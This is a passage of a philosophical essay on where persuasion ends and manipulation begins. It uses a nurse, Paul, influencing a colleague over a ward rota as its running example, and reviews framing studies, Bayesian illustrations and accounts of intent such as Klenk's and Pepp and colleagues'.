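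Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, asked 164 people in the UK to rate 40 techniques for influencing someone in conversation. They placed each technique on a scale from 1 (persuasion) through 4 (manipulation) to 7 (coercion). They also rated, from 1 to 7, how harmful it was, how far it hid the speaker's intentions and how little choice it would leave them. These are some of the average ratings:

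| Technique | Persuasion to coercion | Harm | Hidden intentions | Lack of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting evidence | 2.24 | 2.36 | 3.58 | 3.61 |
| Being friendly and helpful | 2.96 | 2.11 | 5.06 | 2.94 |
| Referring to a group's opinions | 3.44 | 3.16 | 3.51 | 3.14 |
| Making someone feel guilty | 4.49 | 4.56 | 3.13 | 3.69 |
| Peer pressure | 4.87 | 4.60 | 2.66 | 3.61 |
| Threats | 6.60 | 6.17 | 1.71 | 4.31 |

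These people rated peer pressure and guilt as both more manipulative and more open than friendliness, so they evidently didn't think that manipulators must hide their intentions. This favours the pressure view over theories that say manipulators must. But they expected to have exactly as much choice under peer pressure as when someone showed them evidence, which counts against the idea that how manipulative an influence is depends on how hard it is to resist. They may have overestimated how much choice they would have, since people in conformity experiments often go along with a group.

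When Muir and colleagues grouped the ratings statistically, they found two clusters, one for persuasion and one that combined manipulation with coercion. Eighteen techniques belonged mainly to the first, 12 belonged mainly to the second, and 10 were split. Peer pressure was clearly in the second cluster. Referring to a group's opinions was split, with 92 ratings in the persuasion cluster and 64 in the other. Paul's hint in version 3 sounds like a reference to a group's opinions, but he intends it to work as peer pressure, so people might well disagree about it too.

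The study can't settle what manipulation is. Its scale had manipulation at the midpoint, which presupposes the continuum that Cohen rejects. An average near 4 could also come from participants split between persuasion and coercion. The participants imagined someone asking them for money, free work or help with something illegal, so their answers are about actions that benefit the persuader and may not carry over to beliefs. They also knew nothing about their relationship with the speaker, and on Greenspan's account that relationship matters most.

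### An honest warning that the team will be hurt

In version 2, Paul admits that the team's hurt feelings would be no evidence about the rota. On the pressure view, this admission doesn't clear him of manipulation, because it doesn't remove the pressure. But if every truthful remark about other people's feelings were manipulation, it would be manipulative even to warn a colleague that a decision will upset someone.

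Whether Paul is pressuring Dana depends largely on where the hurt comes from. If the team would be hurt whatever he did, he is reporting a reaction he didn't cause, and a considerate colleague might do this to help Dana raise her doubts tactfully. If he has encouraged the team to take doubts personally, or if "the team" mostly means Paul himself, he has helped to cause the reaction he is reporting. As the designer of the rota, he could also reduce the hurt by telling everyone that he welcomes questions about safety. If he warns Dana about their feelings but never does this, his warning looks more like pressure.

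Greenspan says that once the terms of an exchange are made explicit, some exchanges turn out to be quite proper and others to be inappropriate pressure. Paul has at least stated the terms, so Dana can answer that nobody should be hurt by a question about patients. She would be right, because nurses owe each other a hearing on safety and shouldn't withdraw goodwill from a colleague who asks for one. But her complaint may be more against the team than against Paul, since Greenspan allows that a group's habits can put pressure on its members without anyone planning it.

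Dana's doubts can hurt the team only if she shows them, so Paul's warning gives her a reason to keep quiet, and his disclaimer makes it easier for her to go on doubting in private. He is unlikely to change her mind, but he may well stop her from speaking up. If the rota is unsafe, her silence could harm patients as much as a false belief would.

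## The view that fitting a message to a listener's identity can be honest persuasion

Attachments can keep a person from looking at evidence or from speaking up about it. In version 5, Dana's loyalty keeps her from reading the error counts, so better arguments about them won't help. Paul instead has a friend she trusts show them to her. On one view this is honest persuasion, because the counts themselves change her mind.

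### Removing a block

Dan Kahan, who studied identity-protective reasoning, thinks science communicators should choose frames that suit their listeners' values. In an example of his that McKenna gives, a speaker addressing conservatives should present climate change as a chance for businesses to innovate, not as a reason to overthrow capitalism. Kahan says that science "needs better marketing", but unlike an advertiser, he wants people to consider the evidence with an open mind, whatever they then conclude.

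McKenna thinks a conservative who changes her mind this way is being rational. Her values had been a "block" that kept her from recognising good reasons, and once the frame removed it, those reasons convinced her. The argument depends on separating what the persuader does from how the listener responds. A listener can respond to reasons even when the persuader does something other than give them. Conversely, people sometimes accept a careful argument only because it suits their politics.

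This view is plausible in simple cases. A doctor may calm a frightened patient before explaining a diagnosis. Calming her gives her no evidence, but it lets her take in the test results, and she believes the diagnosis because of them. But a frame can also give the listener a new motive to believe. Talk of innovation might make a conservative want to believe in climate change because it casts her own side as the heroes. What she stands to gain or lose would then still influence her belief, but in the opposite direction.

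### Removing a stake's influence and using it

In the earlier calculation, a bad error report should have lowered Dana's confidence that the rota is safe from 50% to 20%. Equally strong evidence in the rota's favour, which would be four times as likely if the rota were safe as if it were unsafe, should raise her confidence to 80%. If her friend's visit only gets Dana to read the counts and weigh them fairly, her confidence will end up at whichever figure the counts support.

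Paul's hint in version 3 gives her a motive to overweight good counts and underweight bad ones. Underweighting bad counts would leave her at 33%, as before. If she took good counts to be eight times as likely on a safe rota, instead of four times, she would reach 89%, which is also too high.

Removing the influence of a listener's stake in a question lets them judge it by the evidence, whereas using that stake pushes them towards one answer regardless of the evidence. To tell these apart, we can ask whether the same method would have helped the listener accept the opposite answer if the evidence had supported it.

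Version 5 does fairly well by this standard, since Dana would probably also have believed her friend about bad counts. But Paul might not have sent the friend if the counts had been bad. He could deal with this by giving her all the figures, including any that count against the rota. Dana might also accept the figures to please her friend, and then Paul would only have replaced one loyalty with another. It would help if the friend said that Paul had asked her to come, and that she wouldn't mind what Dana made of the figures.

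### The geoengineering experiment

The best-known test of Kahan's proposal appears in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, by Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues. They gave about 3,000 people, half American and half English, an article they had assembled from real climate research. It reported that carbon dioxide would leave the atmosphere more slowly than scientists had thought, so planned limits on emissions would not prevent disaster.

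Before reading it, each person read one of three news stories. One called for stricter limits on emissions. Another called for more investment in geoengineering, or large technological projects to counteract climate change. The third, a control, was about making property developers pay for traffic lights.

The researchers compared people they called hierarchical individualists, who tend to value commerce and industry and doubt environmental risks, with egalitarian communitarians, who tend to distrust commerce and take those risks seriously. The two groups disagreed less about whether the climate article was sound when they had first read about geoengineering than when they had first read about emissions limits.

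However, they disagreed about as much after the geoengineering story as after the one about traffic lights. Kahan and colleagues reply that real life has no control condition, because people hear about climate science while arguing over what to do. That is a fair point about politics, but the result is at least as much evidence that talk of emissions limits divides people as it is evidence that talk of geoengineering brings them together.

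Compared with people who read about emissions limits, hierarchical individualists who read about geoengineering rated the article 0.17 points higher on a standardised scale, and egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 points lower. Kahan and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted less hostility between the groups, not more agreement with the article. But it is unclear whether anyone became better at judging evidence. Researchers would need to vary the quality of the article to find out. If the frame removes an obstacle to judging evidence fairly, hierarchical individualists should become more willing to accept strong evidence but not weak evidence, whereas if it gives them a new motive to believe, they should become more willing to accept both.

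The frame was also dishonest. Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, points out that the invented story presented geoengineering as certain to work and as a way to avoid the heavy costs of regulation. A report by the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that capturing carbon dioxide from the air would cost $400 to $1,000 a tonne, far more than most ways of cutting emissions. Skuce suspects that hierarchical individualists would have liked the idea less if they had known it might require carbon pricing and global agreements. A false promise could remove someone's resistance to true climate science, but it would still be a deception.

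A British survey experiment, *Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science*, gave people a brief introduction to cooling the planet by managing sunlight. The introduction made no difference to most people's trust in climate science, but trust rose among conservatives who had first answered a question about paying taxes.

### Affirmation, moral reframing and canvassing

Another way to remove a block is to make the listener feel less threatened before she sees the evidence. In a self-affirmation exercise, she writes about something she values that is unrelated to the dispute, such as her friendships. In theory, being wrong about the dispute then matters less to her opinion of herself.

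Geoffrey Cohen, who ran the experiments on party cues, tested this with Joshua Aronson and Claude Steele in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (2000). Evidence against people's views on capital punishment persuaded them more if they had affirmed themselves first. In a study about abortion, affirmed participants were also more critical of someone who argued for their own side. This result is the best sign that affirmation can remove a bias, because if it simply made people agreeable, they should have been less critical of that speaker.

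Later studies found weaker effects from affirmation. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler's three experiments in *The Roles of Information Deficits and Identity Threat in the Prevalence of Misperceptions* (2019) found that showing people the correct information in a graph reduced their mistaken beliefs, but found only limited evidence that affirmation helped. *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (2022) pooled several research teams' separate studies of political attitudes and beliefs, all of which had found that affirmation had little effect. Affirmation may still work on more personal matters, but it isn't a reliable remedy for political bias.

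Moral reframing means arguing for a position by appealing to values that its opponents hold. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tried this with a message that described pollution as contaminating something pure, since purity matters more to conservatives. The message largely eliminated the difference between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes. People rarely reframe arguments this way unprompted. When Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write something that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, only about 9% appealed to conservative values.

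Larger tests have been less favourable to tailored messages. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026), Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, including Feinberg, first tried to replicate the effects of three well-known strategies with 3,216 people and found only limited evidence for them. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes.

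ScienceUpFirst's summary of the megastudy lists the appeal to purity among the messages that worked best, but the effects of the messages varied little between the parties. If an appeal to purity moves liberals about as much as conservatives, it probably isn't working by removing an obstacle that only conservatives have, so the result is weaker support for Feinberg and Willer than it appears. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* describes a 2025 study by Gligorić, Van Kleef and Rutjens in which messages tailored to American conservatives did not change those conservatives' trust in scientists.

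Joshua Kalla and David Broockman have better evidence for a slower method. Their *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) reports three field experiments in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. The canvassers asked voters for their opinions, listened without judging, and exchanged personal stories with them. In the first experiment, conversations that contained only arguments had no effect, while otherwise identical conversations that included the stories reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months. The effect was small, at 0.08 standard deviations, but lasting effects of any size are unusual in this field.

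The canvassers' patience may have removed an obstacle, since it's easier to reconsider an opinion in front of someone who won't think less of you for having held it. But the stories could also have worked by arousing sympathy, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations. It also measured attitudes towards people and policies, whereas Dana has to settle a question of fact, for which a moving story about one nurse's good week on the new rota would be weak evidence.

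### Whether plain information would do

There is less need to fit a message to listeners' identity if they would accept the evidence anyway. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Alexander Coppock argued from a series of randomised experiments that people on opposite sides usually respond to information by moving in the same direction and by similar amounts, though they may still disagree afterwards because they started far apart. In *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* (2016), Deryugina and Shurchkov found the same pattern when they told people how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Liberals, moderates and conservatives all became more likely to believe it, but not more willing to support new policies or give money.

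These findings count strongly against the idea that political identity usually stops people from taking in evidence. They apply less well to Dana, because experimenters show participants the information, and she hasn't looked at the error counts. The counts can't persuade her until someone gets her to open them, and a trusted friend might be good at that.

Who delivers a message can matter more than how it is framed. Magistro, Debnath and colleagues (2025) varied both in an experiment with 2,123 American voters, reported in *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*. On a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans' trust in the messenger was 4.07 for a Republican and 3.04 for a Democrat. Democrats' trust was 5.77 for a Democrat and 4.51 for a Republican. Sharing a party with the messenger also raised support for solar geoengineering by about 0.4 points among voters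 of each party, while the choice of frame made little difference.

But people who become more favourable to whatever a messenger proposes have not necessarily become more open-minded. The voters may have reasonably trusted someone who shared their values, or just sided with their party. Paul's choice of messenger is ambiguous in the same way, and it is worse if he picks the friend because Dana finds it hard to disagree with her.

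### Unspoken recommendations

Neil Levy gives a different defence of influences that don't look like arguments. A nudge changes how a choice is presented so that people are more likely to pick one option, without forbidding the others. Levy thinks some nudges give people higher-order evidence, such as evidence about what a well-informed person makes of the facts. A trusted employer who enrols staff in a pension scheme gives them such evidence, and they can respond to it sensibly without consciously thinking it through.

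McKenna accepts much of this but isn't sure that "higher-order evidence" is the right name for it. The idea also doesn't fit every nudge. Some urinals have a picture of a fly to improve men's aim, and it is hard to see what recommendation or reason the picture provides.

Levy's argument applies well to version 5. A friend who has read the counts and thinks they are worth Dana's time is giving her evidence that they are. But the argument also applies to version 3, because Paul's remark about the admired nurses is an unspoken recommendation too. So it can show that Dana is reasonable to be influenced, but not that Paul is treating her well, since a person can respond rationally to someone who is wronging her. McKenna makes a similar objection to defending nudging by showing that it is rational to go along with a nudge.

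### Manipulation that does no harm

Sarah Buss and Shlomo Cohen defend such influences without denying that they are manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buss argued in 2005 that manipulation doesn't usually take away a person's ability to choose, because the manipulator is counting on her to choose. Buss also denies that an autonomous person would reject all manipulation. Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate in ways we could fairly call manipulative.

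A critic can reply that autonomy includes being able to achieve one's own aims, and that false beliefs make this harder even for someone who makes her own choices. Dana wants to keep patients safe. If Paul leads her to misjudge the rota, he interferes with that aim, even if she then decides freely.

Shlomo Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation does not always involve any one feature that would make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy. He adds that manipulation is a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other when rational persuasion would fail or make things worse. One of his examples of manipulation is calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a meeting goes smoothly.

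If Dana's friend put her at ease with a joke before showing her the error counts, Cohen could call this harmless manipulation, while McKenna could call it part of honest persuasion. They would disagree mostly about the word "manipulation". The defence is less helpful for version 3. Charm is a large part of what people want from romance, so they make no mistake in letting it influence them, but nobody judging whether a rota is safe for patients wants her own popularity to influence the answer.

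### Objections to choosing the frame

People sometimes defend deliberate framing as unavoidable. A doctor has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and Paul has to send somebody with the figures or bring them himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the counterexample of a man on a crowded train, who can't avoid bumping into other passengers but still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose. Likewise, having to choose a messenger doesn't make every reason for Paul's choice acceptable.

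Keith Dowding's conditions for persuasion in a democracy rule out appeals to reasons the persuader doesn't accept or emotions the persuader doesn't share. An environmentalist who cares nothing about purity would break this rule by telling conservatives that pollution defiles the land. Version 5 seems to pass, because Paul himself regards the error counts as good evidence. But the rule is too strict as it stands. An atheist can reasonably point out to a Christian friend that the Bible condemns gossip, provided she doesn't pretend to be a believer, since the wrong seems to lie in passing off a reason as one's own.

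Amelia Godber and Gloria Origgi count drawing attention to people's political or cultural identities as non-rational persuasion, alongside appeals to emotion. McKenna answers that a non-rational method can still lead to a rational change of mind. This is true, but reminding someone of her identity is a risky way to reduce its influence. If Paul's friend begins by saying "I'm on your side", Dana may start to think of the rota as a matter of sides.

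Tailoring messages could also increase distrust if a whole profession does it. The philosopher Mikkel Gerken doubts that science reporting should appeal to its audience's values, even if doing so works, and prefers reporters to explain how well supported a scientific claim is. Different audiences can compare what they heard, and people who already suspect scientists of having an agenda may take the tailoring as proof. McKenna makes a similar point against Stephen John, who thinks it is sometimes acceptable for climate scientists to leave out uncertainties so that people accept well-established claims. If people are sceptical partly because they doubt scientists' honesty, leaving out uncertainties could make them more sceptical.

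Plain arguments are not always respectful either. McKenna takes an example from George Tsai in which Peter wants his daughter Claire to go to law school instead of studying philosophy, and bombards her with possibly good arguments. Tsai objects that Claire can't weigh the options in her own way because the arguments come from her father, at that moment and in that quantity. In version 1, Paul could do the same to Dana by pressing the error counts on her at the end of a night shift. Sending the friend could give Dana more room to think, or less if she would feel rude turning the friend away.

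### Whether the belief would survive

One possible test of a frame is whether the listener would keep her new belief after learning how and why the persuader chose that frame. The test has some appeal, since readers of the geoengineering story might well reconsider if they learned that the researchers had written it to suit the readers' politics and had left out the costs.

But a belief can survive for bad reasons. Suppose Paul's hint in version 3 wins Dana over, and she spends six months defending the rota to other nurses. If Paul then confesses, she may be too committed to change her mind. He would then pass the test because his hint had worked so well. An influence can outlast its discovery even without that commitment. Cohen describes a daughter who sees that her mother is playing on her guilt and gives in anyway.

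People can also drop a belief after learning how they were persuaded, even when the persuader has done little wrong. Dana might find out that Paul sent her friend, feel that he has been handling her, and dismiss the figures out of annoyance, even though they are accurate and complete. Similarly, in *Affirmed yet Unaware* (2009), David Sherman and colleagues found that a self-affirmation exercise had less effect on people who had learned what it was for. This makes the exercise harder to use openly, but it doesn't show that the people who didn't know its purpose had reasoned badly.

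*How to persuade people, ethically* (Sasi, 2025) warns against leading people to a conclusion they wouldn't hold if they had all the persuader's information. This suggests a better test, which the geoengineering story probably fails and which doesn't depend on Dana's annoyance. But if the rota really is safe, a fully informed Dana would agree with Paul, so the test would also excuse his hint. We still need to ask whether his method would have let her reach the opposite conclusion if the counts had been bad. His hint would have made that harder, and so would his innocent remark in version 4, although he had no wish to influence her.

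## Whether it matters that the effect was intended

If Paul's innocent remark biases Dana as much as his calculated hint does, it isn't obvious why his intention should matter. In version 3 he is counting on her wish to be one of the nurses people look up to, while in version 4 he is just passing on news. In both versions, Dana reads the error report too leniently and ends up equally confident, and her patients run the same risk. But if she later learned what Paul had been thinking, she would probably resent only the calculated hint.

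### Unavoidable influence and deliberate influence

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders of nudges think it isn't manipulative to frame a choice on purpose, because every choice comes framed in some way. A surgeon, for instance, has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Every way of presenting a matter pushes people somewhat towards one response.
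2. So a speaker can't present it without pushing them.
3. Nobody does wrong by doing what they can't avoid.
4. So it isn't wrong to push people in a direction one has picked on purpose.

The conclusion doesn't follow. The surgeon can't avoid giving *some* push, but she can avoid choosing her words to give a particular one. In the packed train example, the crowding is an excuse for bumping into other passengers, but not for pushing his rival out onto the platform.

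The example doesn't show that deliberate framing is always wrong. If the man had shoved a passenger out of the way of a falling suitcase, nobody would complain that he did it on purpose. A surgeon who picks the survival figure because her patient is too frightened to think might likewise have a good defence, that she was helping the patient to think. But she would need that defence even if framing is unavoidable.

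Paul can't use the argument at all. The surgeon has to tell her patient about the risks somehow, but Paul didn't have to mention the nurses.

### What an intention adds

A speaker who intends an effect chooses his words to produce it. In version 3, Paul picks, from everything he could say, the remark most likely to win Dana over. In version 4, he mentions the nurses because he has just heard about them, and on another day he might have passed on news that made her more doubtful. A single remark may sound the same in both versions, but over a year of conversations the Paul of version 3 would push Dana steadily in one direction.

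He would also try something else if the remark failed. Suppose it has a 30% chance of winning Dana over, and Paul has two more remarks ready, each with the same chance. His chance of succeeding with at least one of the three is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The innocent Paul has only one remark and doesn't notice whether it has worked. In version 3 the first remark succeeds, so Dana never finds out about the other two, but she was much less likely to keep her own view than with an innocent colleague.

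Renzo thinks manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks they also do wrong by using people's own agency, which he regards as a special form of using someone as a means. The calculating Paul uses Dana's ability to judge evidence to mislead her. He relies on her being intelligent enough to find possible flaws in the error report, and she will take them seriously because she found them herself.

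An honest arguer also relies on the listener's reasoning to get what he wants, but he wants that reasoning to work properly and accepts that it may lead her to disagree. Renzo also thinks good motives don't remove the wrong. If Paul manipulates Dana for a goal she shares, such as a safe ward, he still doesn't leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue it. None of this applies to version 4, where Paul has no plan that her reasoning would serve.

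### From intended effects to blameless ones

Between a deliberate effect and a pure accident there are several other possibilities. Criminal lawyers have had to sort them out, and *The Language of Mens Rea* describes how the Model Penal Code, a model for American criminal law, divides guilty states of mind into purposeful, knowing, reckless and negligent. With blameless accidents added, Paul's remark could fall anywhere on this scale:

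1. Intended: Paul mentions the nurses because he expects Dana's wish to be one of them to win her over.
2. Foreseen: he wants only to pass on news, but knows that it will play on her wish.
3. Reckless: he realises that it may well play on her wish, and says it anyway without a good reason for taking the risk.
4. Careless: the effect doesn't occur to him, but it would have occurred to a considerate colleague.
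5. Blameless: the effect doesn't occur to him, and nobody could have expected it to, because Dana has never seemed to care what those nurses think.

In version 4 Paul has not thought about the effect, so he is either careless or blameless. Because he designed the rota and would like people to approve of it, he has more reason than most to consider how his remarks might affect a colleague who is still undecided. He would have even more reason if he were writing to every nurse on the ward.

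These distinctions are hard to apply. In experiments described in *The Language of Mens Rea*, people had profound difficulty categorising some of the legal states of mind, especially recklessness. Dana would find it even harder because she has only one sentence from Paul to go on.

The scale also leaves out whether Paul is trying to persuade Dana at all. Marcia Baron, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, thinks a manipulator may aim only to get someone to do what he wants, while showing "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal". Paul might badly want Dana's agreement and say whatever comes into his head: the error counts, then the admired nurses, then how hard he worked on the rota. He wouldn't have planned to use her wish to belong, but he would be content if it won her over.

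Baron's account covers this Paul, which seems right. The Paul of version 4 may be just as thoughtless about the effect of his words, but he isn't trying to persuade Dana. Thoughtlessness is worse in someone who is trying to change another person's mind, because he has taken on a task that calls for some care.

### Intentions that people don't know they have

Baron also thinks a manipulator need not be aware of his aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives when she feels they have been neglecting her. The gifts make the relatives feel guilty, and this is plausibly Joan's aim, although she doesn't consciously intend it. Manne also suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

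Philosophers who require a conscious intention can deny that Joan is manipulating anyone. They would then have trouble explaining why young children often seem manipulative before they are capable of complicated plans. Noggle's 1996 account also has an implication about children that most parents would probably reject. As Werner points out, it implies that a child who sulks to get attention isn't acting manipulatively if she really believes she is entitled to it.

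If Joan can have an aim without knowing it, so can Paul, even if he sincerely says he was only passing on news. His pattern of behaviour would be better evidence than his statement. If he mentions the admired nurses only to colleagues who doubt the rota, and loses interest in the subject once they agree, he probably has a purpose he hasn't admitted to himself. He probably has no such purpose if he tells everyone, including the rota's keenest supporters.

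Almost any remark that happens to help the speaker can look like the product of a hidden wish, so we should be careful about inferring one. A single conversation would not be enough to show that Paul was manipulating anyone. But a pattern like Joan's is evidence of an aim, and it would be odd if people could escape the charge of manipulation just by not examining their own motives.

### Indifference to reasons

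Michael Klenk thinks that manipulation can be open, and that what matters most is an intention the manipulator lacks. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) defines manipulation as influence that has a particular goal and uses means that were not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the target. A manipulator uses whatever works, including good reasons if they do.

Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that manipulators seldom care whether their targets reason badly. A school cafeteria manager who displays healthy food prominently wants the students to eat it. He doesn't want them to choose their lunch for poor reasons, although that may be a side effect. Klenk thinks the manager would seem neither more nor less manipulative if he did want them to reason badly. Even the calculating Paul would be delighted if Dana agreed with him after studying the figures carefully.

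Klenk used to call manipulation "careless" influence. He dropped the word because it suggested laziness, whereas a schemer may plan every detail. But the schemer doesn't care whether his method helps the other person see what reasons she has. This indifference explains why the calculating Paul and Baron's reckless Paul seem to be doing the same sort of thing, although only one is careful.

In version 4, Paul isn't trying to change Dana's mind, and he chose his words to tell her something he thought was true and interesting. He therefore isn't manipulating her under Klenk's definition. In an early paper, Klenk doubted that hidden influence could be manipulation if nobody intended it. He now requires only that the influence has a function. For example, many websites make it hard to cancel a subscription. The design has the function of keeping customers from leaving, and Klenk thinks it can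 have this function even if no particular person intended it.

The definition may cover too much. A man who wears cologne on a date hopes to make an impression, and he didn't choose it to reveal reasons, so he would count as manipulative. Klenk admits that avoiding classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative is still a challenge, and ordinary courtesy and charm raise the same difficulty. One could answer, as Shlomo Cohen does, that such influences are harmless manipulation. But then indifference can't be what makes the calculated hint wrong, and we would need to add that Dana was trying to settle a question on which good reasons matter a great deal.

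It is also hard to tell when someone is indifferent. Klenk suggests comparing the method a person chose with the one they would have chosen if they had wanted to reveal reasons. This works well for Paul, who could have shown Dana the error counts or told her why the nurses had changed their minds, but it works badly for one of Klenk's examples, a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment because they care about it, though she doesn't. A sincere politician might have given the same arguments, so to identify the insincere one we would have to ask what she would have said if bad arguments had been more popular.

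### Manipulation without any intention

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson go further and remove intention from the definition of manipulation. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a short Cardiff University essay based on their paper *Manipulative Machines* (2022), starts with an imaginary Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to find videos that interest people. The algorithm ends up showing them extremist propaganda because even those who find it repulsive keep watching. The viewers seem to have been manipulated, but the engineer never meant this to happen, and the algorithm doesn't appear to have any intentions.

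Defining manipulation as any influence that bypasses or subverts a person's rational decision-making would be a simple way to allow for such cases, but Pepp and her colleagues reject this definition because it would also include cases like Daniel's. Daniel has been sober for three months, after leaving a destructive relationship that revolved around drinking. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner, and he is overcome by a desire to get drunk and relive the early days. The stranger has affected Daniel's desires without engaging his reason, but obviously hasn't manipulated him.

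Their answer is to add a second condition. On their view, a feature or a piece of behaviour is manipulative if:

1. it tends to influence others in ways that bypass their rational decision-making;
2. this tendency is part of the explanation of why the feature or behaviour is there.

The algorithm meets both conditions, since it shows people propaganda partly because propaganda keeps them watching longer than they would rationally choose. The stranger does not meet the second condition, since the effect of the stranger's face on Daniel does not explain why the face looks the way it does.

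The second condition applies to people as well. The organisers of the three-day retreat arrive at a mixture of friendship and isolation just by repeating whatever wins converts, and they would count as manipulating their guests even if they had never thought about why the mixture works. Paul would also count as manipulating Dana if, over the years, his conversations had gone more smoothly whenever he mentioned someone the listener admired, and he had come to do it often without noticing why. The effect on Dana would still not have crossed his mind, as in version 4, but it would no longer be an accident that he says the sort of thing that works on her.

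Whether the remark in version 4 is manipulation therefore depends on how Paul came to make it. He is like the stranger in the restaurant if he said it only because he had just heard the news, but more like the algorithm if he said it out of the habit. That seems a reasonable place to draw a line, although Paul is surely less to blame if he spoke from habit than if he calculated the effect.

A newborn's cry is a harder case for this view. It gets adults out of bed before they have time to think, and babies presumably cry partly because crying has always had this effect on adults. Yet few people would call it manipulation. Pepp and her colleagues could reply that parents would choose to get up anyway if they thought about it, so the cry doesn't lead them away from a rational choice. But this reply requires an account of what people would rationally choose, which is as hard to give as an account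 of which reasons are bad.

The intention-free view and Klenk's also disagree about the politician who gives good arguments that she doesn't care about. Klenk counts her as a manipulator because of how she chose her arguments. The intention-free view depends partly on how a method affects the listener, so it doesn't count her as one as long as voters respond to the arguments by thinking about them.

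Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that it is a mistake to analyse much of social media's influence as manipulation, because standard accounts presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude and in many cases nobody has one. Graff still regards the influence as a moral problem, so the disagreement with Pepp and her colleagues is partly about what to call it. Dana could have a fair complaint about version 4 even if "manipulation" is the wrong word for what happened.

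### Manipulation, blame and the quality of the belief

People who argue about whether intention matters may be asking whether Paul manipulated Dana, how much he is to blame, or whether she now has worse grounds for her belief. His intention doesn't affect the answers to these questions in the same way.

Whether he manipulated her depends on the definition. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require an intention, Baron requires only the reckless pursuit of a goal, and Pepp and her colleagues require no intention at all. Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) also distinguishes manipulating someone from behaving as a result of manipulation, and counts behaviour as manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. Suppose a previous manager gave the worst shifts to any nurse who questioned the admired group, and Dana learned to defer to them. On this view, her silence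 about the rota in version 4 might be manipulated behaviour even though Paul has done nothing manipulative.

The idea helps explain why Dana might feel used even after learning that Paul meant no harm. It also uses the word "manipulation" very broadly, since many injustices affect what people do without anyone calling them that. It would be clearer to say that Dana has a complaint against the old manager, who gave her a reason to fear disagreeing.

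Blame depends much more on Paul's state of mind. Other things being equal, he is most to blame if he intended the effect and not at all if he couldn't have expected it. But intention is neither necessary nor sufficient for blame. If Paul carelessly repeats ward gossip to every doubtful nurse when patients' safety is at stake, he may deserve more blame than if he deliberately uses the same trick to get a friend to try a new café. Few people would blame the interrogator who deliberately plays on a terrorist's feelings to find a bomb.

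Paul's intention might also affect how much people blame *Dana*. In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw asked whether observers blame someone less for an immoral act if another person created the constraint they acted under and intended the act. They concluded that the other person's intentions alter moral judgments by changing how observers reason about causes. If Dana kept quiet about an unsafe rota and a patient came to harm, observers might therefore judge her differently if Paul had planned her silence. The comparison is rough, because Paul hasn't constrained her in any strict sense. Dana would also have known as much about the rota in either case.

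Paul's intention does not by itself make Dana's belief less justified. If she plays down the error report to fit in with the admired nurses, she makes the same mistake whether or not he wanted her to. But his intention usually affects which news he passes on, and therefore how strong that news is as evidence.

To keep the sums simple, suppose Paul tells Dana about one admired nurse who supports the rota. Each of these nurses makes up her own mind, and has an 80% chance of supporting a safe rota and a 40% chance of supporting an unsafe one. If Paul reports the opinion of whichever nurse he happened to meet, her support is twice as likely on a safe rota, and it should raise Dana's confidence from 50% to 67%. If he asks three nurses and reports only a supporter, his chance of having one to report is:

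- 1 − 0.2³ = 99% if the rota is safe;
- 1 − 0.6³ = 78% if the rota is unsafe.

The news is then only about 1.27 times as likely if the rota is safe as if it isn't, so it should raise Dana's confidence to just 56%. Since she doesn't know that Paul asked around, her confidence will rise to 67% either way. She reasons equally well in both cases, but when Paul has selected the news, she ends up more confident than it warrants.

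This harm comes from the selection, which can be innocent. If Paul spends all his breaks with people who like the rota, he may bring Dana equally one-sided news without meaning to. If every admired nurse really has come round, as he says in both versions, he isn't leaving out any dissenters among them, though he may still have picked that group because other nurses have doubts. So Dana has good reason to ask how Paul got his news, whatever she thinks of his motives.

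### What changes when Paul finds out

Suppose that the day after the innocent conversation, a colleague tells Paul that Dana has stopped asking about the error counts because she wants those nurses to accept her. If manipulation requires an intention, learning this can't make his earlier remark manipulative. But if he makes the same remark to her again, he will at least foresee the effect it may have.

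He might repeat the remark because it works, which is version 3. Or he might repeat it while telling himself that he is still only passing on news. The theories agree more about this case. Manne could say that he has an aim he won't admit, as Joan does. Klenk would ask whether he chose the remark to help Dana see reasons. For Pepp and her colleagues, it would be enough that he keeps repeating it partly because of its effect on her, however he describes it to himself.

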